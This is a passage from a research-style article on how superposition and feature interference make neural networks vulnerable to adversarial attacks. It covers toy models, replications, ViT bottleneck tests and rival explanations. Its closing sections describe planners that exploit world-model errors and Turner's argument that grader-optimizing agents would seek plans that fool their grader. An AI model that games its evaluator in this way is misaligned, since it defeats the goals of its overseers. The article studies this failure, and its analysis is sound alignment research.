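The two layouts use the same number of dimensions and span the same space. Stevinson and colleagues therefore argue that low rank, meaning too few independent directions, does not explain attacks by itself. Rank limits where an attack can act, but the arrangement of the directions determines which inputs it changes.

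To test the formula, they ran PGD on five trained networks of each size and compared the changes it found with the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random changes had a similarity of about zero. With a bias and a ReLU added to the scores, the averages for the two larger sizes were still 0.96 and 0.92. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients matched the predictions less closely. One that estimates gradients from the network's outputs reached 0.86 and 0.79 at the two larger sizes, and one based on random search reached 0.55 at the largest.

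An independent replication by Second Look Research in 2026 got similarities of 1.00 at all three sizes, probably because it kept running PGD after the network's answer first changed, whereas the original attack stopped there. The group's set of trained networks, *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, comes with a warning that where its numbers differ from the original ones, neither should be assumed wrong.

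The replication also added a stricter baseline, made up of only the random changes that fooled the network. These had similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the predicted attack. Any successful attack would therefore partly match the prediction, especially in the smallest network, but PGD still matched it much better than this baseline did.

These high similarities are weaker evidence about superposition than they might seem, because the proposition holds whether or not the directions overlap. If all the classes are perpendicular, the predicted attack just raises the target's numbers and lowers those of the current class. In the replication, attacks matched the formula even in networks without superposition, where they failed to produce an error. The match shows that PGD finds the best attack on a nearly linear network, but testing whether overlaps make the attack succeed requires changing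 the overlaps.

### Removing the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues first gave the network as many dimensions as classes, and training made the class directions perpendicular. None of 1,000 attacks on this network succeeded, whatever their size.

Widening the network is a less decisive control than it appears. A network with a dimension for every class can compute every sum exactly, so its answer changes only when the correct answer does, and adversarial examples are impossible by definition. A narrower network has to lose some information. Widening therefore removes the overlaps and also gives the network enough capacity for the task, and the experiment can't show which of these matters.

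To separate them, the researchers varied the number of classes in networks with two and five dimensions. The table gives the percentage of inputs the networks classified correctly under attack, along with the results of the replication.

| Classes per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
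|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The values in every column fall as the dimensions get more crowded. Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that can't fully explain the drop, because in both studies networks with ten classes in five dimensions were more robust than networks with six classes in two dimensions.

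The 92.0% in the first row seems to conflict with the absence of successful attacks, probably because this measure counts every changed answer, including those where the attack actually made another group's sum the largest.

The replication differs most from the original on the effect of width. In the original, the wider network is more robust whenever classes have to share dimensions, which Stevinson and colleagues interpret as a separate benefit of capacity. In the replication, the wider network is less robust at two classes per dimension, about equally robust at three, and more robust at four.

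The replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which probably explains why its two-dimensional networks were usually more robust. Its attack was also stronger, with larger steps and five random starting points. The paper describes such an attack, but the released code didn't include the random starts. Running that code unchanged gave 95.0% for five classes in five dimensions and 97.0% for ten, so the decline doesn't appear at first with the weaker attack. The general trend seems reliable, but any single percentage depends heavily on how long the network trained and how strong the attack was.

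In another control, Stevinson and colleagues kept the network the same width but forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. They then attacked the network along the classes that still overlapped. The attacks left the perpendicular class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts. This supports the idea that interference in that layer can't activate a goal feature that has a dimension to itself, since changing one class can't raise the readout of another class perpendicular to it.

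The replication also found that, within the same network, attacks between two classes succeeded more often when the interference affecting that pair was stronger. Capacity can't explain this difference as easily, because the width and the number of classes are the same for every pair. Some pairs may be harder to attack for other reasons, but this comparison tests the overlaps more directly than widening the network does.

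### Why one attack works on several networks

The formula depends only on the overlaps between directions, and rotating all the directions together doesn't change them. This gives the paper's second proposition, that two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation or a reflection have the same best attack. For a rotation Q, the proof is one line:

(Qvᵢ) · (Qwₜ − Qwₛ) = vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ).

An attacker who can't see a network could therefore train another one, attack it, and use the same attack on the original, if both networks arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether correlations in the data lead networks to do so. The classes were independent in one condition, came in pairs that were active together in another, and formed a circle in the third, where neighbors tended to be active together and distant classes rarely were.

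For seven classes in two dimensions, the tables of overlaps in networks trained from different random starts had an average correlation of 0.23 for independent classes, 0.47 for pairs and 0.88 for the circle. The share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose in the same order, from 18% to 32% to 94%.

Pairing determines much less of the layout in larger networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between layouts was 0.17 for independent classes and 0.25 for pairs, but still 0.80 for the circle. The data would apparently need a good deal of structure for an attacker to predict the layout.

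The conditions also differ in ways other than layout. In the circle, neighboring classes are often active together, so the two largest sums may often be close, in which case many small changes would fool any network. This could explain some of the increase in transfer. The replication found the same trend but different rates for the pairs and the circle, which it attributes to different settings.

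### When correlated features merge

Stevinson and colleagues described networks as arranging features that often occur together so that they interfere as little as possible. In the replication of their work, however, such features tended to tilt toward each other.

The paper varied how often each class and its partner were active together. When the network had enough dimensions, the partners' directions stayed nearly perpendicular or moved apart, however often the two occurred together. In a narrow network, their directions moved closer together as the correlation grew, until all the classes shared about three directions.

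Elhage and colleagues saw pairs of correlated features merge in a model with two dimensions and six features, grouped into three pairs. When each feature was active less than about 5% of the time, every feature kept its own direction. As activity increased, the pairs merged one after another, and all three had merged by about 25%. If the model has room for only one direction for features a and b, it stores their sum, (a + b)/√2, and drops their difference, (a − b)/√2.

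Experiments in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* suggest that the number of dimensions in a model determines how it arranges its features. When 12 features were correlated in a circle, models with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in the same circle, with related features close together. Models with six to ten dimensions arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and models with 12 dimensions gave each feature its own dimension.

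Two features collide when a model merges them into one direction. If "diamond" and "blue cushion" share a direction, a blue cushion alone gives the same activation vector as a diamond alone. An optimizer can then activate the diamond feature with just a blue cushion, instead of carefully combining small changes. A search for many weak overlaps would miss this collision.

### Attacks on features that don't overlap

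Superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make these networks vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. They represented each input number as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its value. The network learned to convert the numbers into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and to combine them with the rules of trigonometry. It stored these features along perpendicular directions and answered every problem correctly.

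PGD could still fool the network by changing the zeros slightly. The changes formed waves at the same frequencies the network used, which distorted the sines and cosines it calculated. None of these attacks transferred to networks that had learned other frequencies.

The researchers then built an attack from waves at those frequencies, without using gradients. For the problem 0 + 0, it succeeded with a change of length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for changing a single entry. They then tried certified training, which aims to guarantee correct answers for all changes up to a set size. It raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 85% for changes of up to 0.005 per entry, but larger changes at the same frequencies still worked.

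Here the attacker changes the true features themselves. The inputs are lists of many small values, which never occur in the data because no whole number corresponds to such a list. Perpendicular directions prevent one feature from raising another's readout, but they can't prevent an unusual input from giving a feature the wrong value.

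## Tests in trained image classifiers and rival explanations

Nobody has a list of the features in a classifier trained on photographs, so researchers can't compare an attack with every overlap as they did in the toy models. Stevinson and colleagues therefore studied only the last step of classification, where the network's weights give each class a known direction. They found that attacks follow the overlaps when the class directions are crowded together. But the classifiers were about as easy to fool when the directions weren't crowded, so overlap between classes can't be the only cause of their vulnerability.

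### Squeezing the class directions together

The researchers trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and added a bottleneck just before the final layer, called the head. The bottleneck compresses the network's representation of an image into m numbers, which the head turns into a score for each class. With ten classes, all the class directions must share a plane when m = 2, while m = 10 provides one dimension per class.

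The test compares two profiles, which are lists with one number per class. Suppose an attack changes the network's answer from a source class s to a target class t. The latent profile comes from the head's weights. If the activation vector moves straight along wₜ − wₛ, the score of any class c changes in proportion to

w_c · (wₜ − wₛ).

The input-space profile measures how much PGD's attack on the pixels favors or suppresses each class. If overlaps guide the attack, the two profiles should be positively correlated.

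The researchers left the source and target classes out of this test because every successful attack has to raise the target's score relative to the source's. If all the class directions were perpendicular, the latent profile would be 1 for the target, −1 for the source and 0 for every other class, and those two nonzero entries could produce a high correlation without any interference. The other classes aren't involved in the change of label, so a match among them is better evidence that overlaps shape the attack.

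The table gives the average correlation between the two profiles on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It also covers two other kinds of network, the convolutional ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor a transformer's attention. The attacks on the transformers could change each color value by up to 2 on the 255-point scale.

| Dimensions per class | Transformer, 10 classes | Transformer, 100 classes | ResNet-50, 10 classes | ResNet-50, 100 classes | MLP-Mixer, 10 classes | MLP-Mixer, 100 classes |
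|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The correlation rises in every column as the bottleneck tightens. With attacks four times as large, the transformers show the same trend, but weaker, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.78 for ten classes and 0.29 to 0.49 for 100.

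The loss of accuracy that a tight bottleneck can cause doesn't explain the trend. ResNet-50 classified about 83% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly at every width, while its correlation more than doubled.

Some of the increase may reflect only the number of dimensions. In the ten-class ResNet-50, the average size of the overlaps was 0.60 with two dimensions, close to the 0.61 for ten directions spaced evenly around a circle. With ten dimensions it was 0.12, close to the 0.11 for ten directions spread as far apart as possible. With only two dimensions, an activation vector also has few ways to move toward the target, so even a randomly chosen successful attack would partly match the latent profile. Random attacks similarly matched part of the formula in the replication of the toy-model experiments. A baseline of randomly chosen successful attacks would show how much of the 0.89 is due to the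 attack's choice of pixels.

Stevinson and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, can produce the pattern without a bottleneck. This agrees with the toy models in which correlated features overlapped when training penalized large weights, and it matters because weight decay is routine in training. However, the networks in the last row of the table also had some weight decay, and their correlations were low, so the strength of the decay probably matters.

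### Vulnerable with or without a bottleneck

The transformers with ten dimensions for ten classes classified 89.1% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 13.8% of attacked ones. With two dimensions, the figures were 57.6% and 11.5%. Stevinson and colleagues also tested the networks on images with common damage, such as blur, noise and simulated weather. Accuracy on these fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the bottleneck narrowed, roughly in line with accuracy on undamaged images. They argue that a general loss of capacity can't explain the networks' vulnerability to attack, because it would have reduced robustness to attack and to common damage together.

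That seems right, but the same results count against overlapping class directions as the main cause. The most compressed network kept about 20% of its correct answers under attack, while the uncompressed one kept 15%, so giving every class its own dimension didn't protect the network. The attacks apparently exploit overlaps in the head when those overlaps are large and something else when they aren't.

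An experiment in the first version of the paper gave a different result. The researchers trained a smaller transformer, froze it, and fitted bottlenecks of different widths to it. Under a small attack, 62% of correct answers stayed correct with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 82% with a ten-dimensional one. Under an attack five times as large, 5% and 11% stayed correct. Freezing the transformer isolates the effect of the bottleneck better than retraining everything. But the narrowest version was only 54% accurate before any attack, compared with 81% for the widest, so more of its correct answers may have been correct by a small margin. In the later experiment, the earlier layers could adapt to the bottleneck during training, which may be why the difference disappeared.

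The bottleneck only partly explains the attacks in the first version. When the researchers gave the same attacked images to the original transformer, its class scores shifted in a similar pattern, though not enough to change its answers.

In the first version, different training runs also produced similar layouts, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together, and attacks transferred between runs more often when the bottleneck was tighter. An exception was a transformer pretrained on about 14 million photographs and then adapted to CIFAR-10. Its class directions were almost evenly spaced, in a different order each time. The researchers think confusion between classes normally determines the layout, and this network made almost no mistakes. An attacker would therefore have more trouble predicting the layout of a classifier that starts from a large pretrained network, as many now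 do.

In all these tests, the "features" are the class directions in the last layer. Shi and colleagues point out that the tests measure interference in the head and don't apply the attack formula to features recovered from earlier layers. A "diamond present" feature in a middle layer might overlap with thousands of unlabeled features, and the head's weights wouldn't show any of them.

In a preliminary experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Stevinson and colleagues attacked 10,000 images until CLIP misclassified them all, then replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's approximation. Doing this at three earlier layers corrected only 1% or 2% of the errors. Doing it at the eleventh of the 12 layers corrected 11%, but also caused errors on 14% of the unaltered images. Most of an attack's effect therefore remains in the directions that the SAE has learned, but this doesn't show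 whether the attack activated those directions through interference.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Researchers can also test the role of superposition by comparing ordinary networks with networks trained to resist attacks. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in their toy models, where the ordinary network they examined had about twice the average interference of its adversarially trained counterpart. Nobody can count the features of a real classifier this way, so researchers rely on indirect measures, two of which have given conflicting results.

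Gorton and Lewis used the error of SAEs to compare superposition across networks. They took versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and trained SAEs to approximate each one's activations using only 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. The approximations were more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret higher error as a sign of more superposition, because the SAE then has more features to learn, more of them active at once, and more overlap to disentangle.

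Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations, so the lower SAE error after adversarial training doesn't simply reflect smaller numbers. They said they had no hypothesis for what else could have lowered the error. Adversarial training may have lowered it by making the network discard information. Activations that vary in fewer ways are easier to approximate, even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. Shi and colleagues also caution that Gorton and Lewis didn't test other influences on SAE error.

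Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE directions were active on ordinary and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks activate many overlapping features. In earlier layers, the count rose by only 12% to 39%. The increase could also occur because an SAE needs more directions to describe any unfamiliar input. However, a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step raised the last-stage count by only 2%. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore not enough to cause the increase, although the single-step attack is also weaker.

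Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs to estimate the number of features directly. Let pᵢ be direction i's share of the total activation across many inputs. The effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

H is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. F is 4 if four directions have equal shares, and about 1.2 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the number of effective features per neuron, and the researchers treat anything above 1 as superposition.

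They then applied PGD training to networks of various sizes. The number of effective features rose by up to 100% on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even on ten-class tasks. The researchers conclude that networks add features that help them resist attacks if they have spare capacity, and otherwise lose features. These results contradict the prediction that greater robustness always comes with less superposition.

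The results also differed between layers of the same network. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the deeper layers ended with up to four times as many as they started with. This growth disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Some patterns remain unexplained. With three classes, for instance, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger adversarial training reduced it.

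In 100 toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights, but it depends heavily on the SAE. When the penalty that keeps few directions active was too weak, larger SAEs kept splitting features into smaller pieces, and the count kept growing. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to compare networks, not as a literal count. The measure reflects how evenly a network uses its features, not how much their directions overlap, so two networks with the same count could have quite different interference.

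The two studies may not conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so ResNet18 probably has little spare capacity there, and Bereska and colleagues would also predict a loss of features. The measures can also move in opposite directions. If a robust network used more features overall but fewer at a time, F could rise while the SAE's error fell.

The risk to a particular feature depends on its own overlaps with other features, so the total number of features is a poor guide to that risk. The total can also be a poor guide to the robustness of a whole network. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained toy models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

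### Errors that don't need overlapping features

The modular-addition network that Stevinson and colleagues trained had perpendicular features but was still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Random noise had to be 12 times as long as PGD's attack to fool it. The network adds up waves at several frequencies to find the answer, so a successful attack has to disrupt more than one of them. The researchers call this weakness algorithmic brittleness, because the algorithm fails when its values are slightly wrong. Only this explanation predicts that attacks will contain the frequencies the network has learned.

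Bereska and colleagues found a similar lack of superposition in networks that sort or reverse sequences. Compressing these networks into fewer neurons never produced more than one effective feature per neuron, and compressing them too far made them fail. The researchers think this is because the tasks use most of their features on every input, so sharing dimensions would cause constant interference. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the two weaknesses could still combine, with interference in an early layer passing slightly wrong values to a brittle later calculation, but they haven't tested this.

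An older explanation, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015, is that networks respond too linearly to their inputs. Suppose a readout is a weighted sum of Caffenet's 154,587 color values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker changes every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the readout, the readout rises by 154,587 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only 0.004.

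Small contributions add up as they do in interference, but they come from pixels rather than other features. If this explanation is right, even a feature with its own dimension can be vulnerable, and vulnerability will grow with the number of inputs. The toy networks with perpendicular class directions don't rule this out, because any change that altered their answer also altered the correct one, whereas tiny changes to every pixel of a photograph leave the correct answer the same.

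Other explanations concern the shape of the decision boundary. According to one, almost every point in a high-dimensional space is close to an error. For example, inputs might be spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, with a classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. If the errors form a single round cap, half of all inputs are within about 0.07 of an error, although two random inputs are typically 1.4 apart. Any other shape would leave inputs at least as close to an error. On this account, the distance to an error depends only on the error rate and the distribution of inputs, so rearranging a network's features won't help unless the network also makes fewer errors. The account's weakness is that it doesn't identify which small change to an input will cause an error. Photographs also aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so these numbers don't apply directly to them.

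Other work attributes adversarial vulnerability to low-rank weight matrices, which transmit changes in only a few independent directions. Training can leave such a matrix unbalanced, so that it multiplies changes in one direction by 10, say, and changes in another by 0.1. An attacker would then use the first direction regardless of what the classes mean. The interference explanation instead predicts which unrelated classes the attack will involve. The toy example with two layouts of three classes supports interference, since the best attack differed between the layouts even though the rank was the same. The bottleneck experiments can't fully separate the two explanations, though, because tightening a bottleneck both lowers the rank and increases the overlaps.

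These causes can coexist in one network. PGD searches for any small input change that causes a misclassification, whatever the underlying weakness. Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition may be the main weakness in networks with little capacity and a secondary one in others.

### Evidence that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that many of these attacks exploit real patterns in photographs rather than causing misfires. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict the correct label, but people can't interpret them and small changes can destroy them. For example, light from a real diamond might leave a faint grain in the camera's image. If the grain appeared only in the training photographs with diamonds, using it would help a network classify them correctly. An attacker could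 then add the grain to a picture of an empty pedestal to get it classified as a diamond.

Their evidence comes from altering the training data. Networks trained on images with only non-robust features still classified normal images well, and networks trained on images with only robust features resisted attacks even without adversarial training. In another experiment, the researchers attacked each training image toward a wrong class and gave it that class's label. An image might look like a dog to a person but have the label "cat". A network trained on such images still learned to recognize ordinary cats, so the attack must have added something also present in real pictures of cats.

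This account predicts that vulnerability depends on the training data, whereas interference predicts that it also depends on how a network arranges its features. Both predictions have support, since changing that arrangement in the toy models also changed which attacks worked. But the experiment with wrong labels doesn't decide between the two accounts. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine interfering parts of useful circuits, in which case the second network would still learn something about cats from them. The attack formula from the toy models supports this. The target feature overlaps completely with itself, so even an attack that relies mostly on interference would contain a little of the real target feature.

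It is also unclear how useful the non-robust patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are real features, because researchers extracted them from networks trained on labels. A pattern that helps these networks predict labels may be a shortcut specific to that kind of training.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* connects the two accounts. In its main experiment, a toy model had to store 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features. After adversarial training, the model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, whereas a normally trained model kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Lower superposition would then be partly a side effect of robustness rather than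 its cause.

The experiment's design almost guaranteed this result, however. A weak feature's value never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks had a length of roughly 1, so an attack could create or erase a weak feature completely. In a second experiment with equally strong features, adversarial training still dropped more features than normal training did, and the dropped features generally had more positive overlaps than the ones it kept. Interference may therefore also influence which features a model keeps.

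If Ilyas and colleagues are right about a particular attack, the "diamond present" feature is responding to evidence that was reliable in the training data. The activation is spurious because the diamond is absent, but its cause is a learned correlate, like the blue cushion but invisible to people. Giving the feature its own dimension would not help, because it would still respond to the grain, but training on pictures of empty pedestals with the same grain might help.

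Unaltered photographs could help tell the two causes apart. If the attack adds a non-robust feature, photographs that naturally contain more of the added pattern should show diamonds more often. If it adds a combination of unrelated features that happen to overlap with the diamond's direction, the pattern should have little or no relationship to diamonds in these photographs.

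## When the spurious route is the cheaper one for an optimizer

If an optimizer gets the same score for real and spurious activation of a goal feature, it will tend to settle on whichever is easier to produce or turns up first. In the linear model of superposition, the overlaps between feature directions determine how easy each one is. The spurious route becomes easier when a layer has enough features per dimension, although this depends on how ease is measured and which features the optimizer can change.

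### Comparing the two routes

Suppose a layer represents n features in m dimensions, and every feature direction has length 1. An optimizer can change the features by any amounts whose squares add up to no more than 1. Its score is the readout for "diamond present".

If it spends the whole budget on the diamond feature, the readout rises by 1. If it leaves that feature at zero, it has to rely on the others. Its best choice is then to change each one in proportion to its overlap with the diamond feature, the rule that Stevinson and colleagues derived for attacks on classifiers. If oᵢ is the overlap of feature i, the readout rises by

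√S, where S = o₁² + o₂² + …

The spurious route therefore achieves more with the same budget whenever S is greater than 1.

Because overlaps can't all be small, S averages at least n/m − 1 across the features. When there are more than twice as many features as dimensions, this average exceeds 1, so at least one feature must be easier to raise through interference than directly, however the network arranges its directions. With four features per dimension, the average is at least 3, and a feature with S = 3 gains √3, or about 1.7.

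Equivalently, raising the readout by 1 takes a squared change of 1 through the diamond feature itself, but a total of only 1/S, or a third, through the other features. In the network with 400 features in 100 dimensions, each of the other 399 features would typically change by about 0.03.

An optimizer scored only on the readout would do best by combining the routes. With S = 3, the best combination raises the readout by 2, and a quarter of that rise comes from the diamond feature. In general, the diamond's share is 1/(1 + S), which is the feature's capacity. The optimizer would still produce a faint diamond, along with many small unrelated changes.

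### How the result depends on its assumptions

Squaring the changes favors spreading them across many features. Ten changes of 0.1 add up to a penalty of 0.1, while a single change of 1 has a penalty of 1. If the penalty is instead proportional to the size of each change, changing the real diamond always requires the smallest penalty, though another feature can tie with it. This is because each other feature raises the readout, per unit of change, by no more than its overlap with the diamond, which is 1 only if the two share the same direction. If an optimizer can instead change every feature by the same small amount, much as PGD can change every pixel, the other features in the 400-feature network could together raise the readout about 28 times as much as the diamond alone, assuming the overlaps follow a bell curve.

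Some features may also be harder to change than others. If changing the diamond feature takes k times as much effort as changing any other feature by the same amount, the spurious route takes less effort whenever S exceeds 1/k. If k is 100 because diamonds are hard to make, S only has to exceed 0.01. If k is 0.1 because the diamond is already in the vault and someone only has to lock the door, S must exceed 10. The average S is guaranteed to exceed 10 only when there are more than 11 features per dimension.

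The calculation also assumes that features can change in either direction. If the other features are all absent and can't go below zero, the optimizer can only increase them, so only the positive overlaps are useful. If these account for half of S, the gain at four features per dimension falls from 1.7 to 1.2, and the break-even point rises from two features per dimension to three.

If all the overlaps are negative, this restriction leaves no spurious route. For example, an opposite pair has S = 1, which is exactly the break-even point in the linear calculation, but raising either feature can only lower the other's readout.

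A threshold on the diamond readout doesn't change the comparison, because both routes have to pass it. Thresholds on the other features matter more. If an earlier layer filters out traces of a curtain as faint as 0.03, the optimizer can't spread its changes so thinly. If every feature must be either fully on or fully off, it takes about five well-chosen features in the 400-feature network to match the signal from one diamond. The spurious route is then easier only if a diamond is more than five times as hard to produce as a curtain.

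### Which features an optimizer can change

So far, the optimizer has been able to set every feature separately, but real actions usually change many features together. Opening a curtain also changes the light, the shadows and the reflections on the glass, and the optimizer may be unable to get the right amount of shadow without changing the light and reflections too.

Suppose a planner can protect the diamond directly and also has 20 other kinds of action, each of which changes the remaining 399 features in fixed proportions. Combining these actions gives access to only 20 of the 399 independent ways those features could change. If the available changes are unrelated to the diamond's overlaps, they capture about 20/399 of S on average, which reduces S from 3 to 0.15 and the gain from 1.7 to 0.39. The planner would need about 133 independent kinds of action to break even.

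A search over raw inputs comes closest to the ideal calculation. Caffenet, for example, receives more than 150,000 color values, and PGD can adjust all of them. PGD may not be able to produce every combination of features, but it has many more options than someone moving objects around a vault. Adversarial training can apparently make the route through many small overlaps less useful. In the toy models that Gorton and Lewis trained this way, attacked inputs activated about as few features as normal inputs did.

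If the layer that contains the goal feature is not frozen, gradient descent on the weights has a much easier way to raise the readout. Adding 1 to that feature's bias raises the readout by 1 for every input, with or without a diamond. If the layer is frozen, gradient descent can raise the readout only by changing the network that chooses actions. When gradients pass through the frozen feature, they show which small changes in its input would raise the readout, which is the information PGD uses. When the network receives only a score, training has to find such changes by trial and error.

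A policy, meaning a learned rule for choosing actions, has to produce its inputs physically. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a spurious route only after the policy has tried it, so an exploit may be easy to carry out but very hard to find. For instance, there are about 82 billion ways to choose five of the other 399 features. The policy can find useful features one at a time if each raises the reward a little, but if the reward stays at zero until the readout passes a threshold, the policy gets no signal from partial progress. Once it finds a scene that raises the readout, though, it gets the same reward as it would for a real diamond.

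### Planners that search their own predictions

A planner can evaluate a spurious route without trying it. Before acting, it compares thousands of plans using a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether longer searches find better plans or just errors in the world model.

The study used published world models that predict activation vectors instead of images. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final vector is close to the vector for that picture, so its goal depends on an internal representation. The main search method, the cross-entropy method, tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results and generates new sequences similar to them. It repeats this for 30 rounds.

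In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall. The researchers carried out the planner's current plan after every round, always from the same starting position. The success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

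The final plan lost 14% to 68% of the solved problems in seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six. A longer search is therefore not always harmful, even when the planner optimizes only the predicted result.

Restricting the planner to actions within the range seen in training gave only partial protection. In the wall task, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moved a cube, the share stayed at 16%, and only 3% of the planned actions had been outside that range before the restriction. The planner was combining ordinary actions into sequences whose results the model predicted wrongly.

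These errors have a different cause from the collisions and interference described in earlier sections. In the wall task, as the search continued, the agent ended up in places whose actual activations were farther from the goal's. The encoder's activations showed the failure, but the world model hadn't predicted it. The researchers traced this to the training data, where the recorded positions showed only half the movement visible in the images. After they corrected the positions and trained the model further, the planner lost only 5% of the solved problems, and its success rate was 82%.

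The agent can also notice this kind of error after acting, because its new observation doesn't match the goal. When the researchers let it plan again, it solved 88% of the wall problems by the second plan, although each search in this test stopped after 10 rounds. If a real scene caused the spurious activation, the agent wouldn't notice the error this way, because the readout would still be high after it carried out its plan.

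A mathematical result suggests that ruling out all exploitable errors in a world model is too much to ask. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order. If J is a policy's real average reward and Ĵ is the model's prediction, this means that for some policies π and π′,

J(π) > J(π′), but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Suppose an agent can adjust its policy slightly in any direction. The paper proves that, leaving aside cases in which all policies have the same value, a model must rank at least one pair of policies wrongly unless it reproduces the real ranking exactly. If some adjustment raises the model's value and lowers the real value, or the reverse, it produces a wrongly ranked pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere, the two values always increase in the same direction, so the rankings must be identical.

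This doesn't show that a planner will choose a bad policy, because a model would count as exploitable even if it ranked a way of guarding the diamond that worked 89.9% of the time above one that worked 90% of the time. The paper also considers a weaker requirement that tolerates small errors, and derives how far ahead an agent can plan while meeting it.

### Turner's argument about graders

The results so far concern searches that happen to find errors. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue that some designs give an agent a reason to look for errors. Their main example is an AI meant to produce as many diamonds as possible. It has an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce.

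Suppose training works perfectly and the actor optimizes only for high grades. A plan that produces diamonds gets a high grade, but so does a plan that causes the grader to overestimate how many diamonds there are. If the second plan gets the higher grade, the actor will choose it. Turner calls this grader optimization.

An actor can exploit a grader without tampering with a physical device. The grader might be a calculation inside the agent, such as how strongly its diamond concept activates when it imagines the future a plan would bring about. The highest-scoring plan would then be the one that activates the concept most strongly. That plan could involve something other than diamonds, in which case spurious activation of a goal feature would determine what the agent builds.

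Turner and Baker compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about what the mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child learns more about the mother's judgment, that child finds ways to earn her approval without working, such as spending time near a teacher the mother is attracted to.

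The argument relies on the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. Suppose that all plans are equally good and the errors in their grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top-graded plan's expected overestimate then grows slowly as the search widens, from about 1.5 with 10 plans to 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million.

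Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. If one plan in a million completely fools the grader, an agent that considers 10 plans will almost certainly not find one, but an agent that considers 10 million almost certainly will. The number of possible plans also grows very quickly with the number of steps. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans.

Turner's argument concerns what a trained agent is trying to achieve, so choosing the best of a few ideas or using grades as rewards in training doesn't count as grader optimization. Turner also accepts that the problem should be fairly mild if the agent has only a few possible actions. A grader that rewards only one exact plan, written in advance by people, can't mistakenly reward another, so the difficulty comes from plans that nobody could have specified beforehand.

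On this account, an agent that values diamonds would use its concept of a diamond to decide what to think about. It might consider studying that concept for weaknesses, but it would predict that this produces no diamonds and go back to improving its manufacturing methods. It could still make a mistake without looking for one. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, also from 2022, Turner concludes that a grader able to withstand every plan is unnecessary and extremely hard to build.

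Mini and colleagues planted a cheese activation in a maze agent, which walked toward it, so the agent followed an error that it had not sought out.

### Is a value function also a grader?

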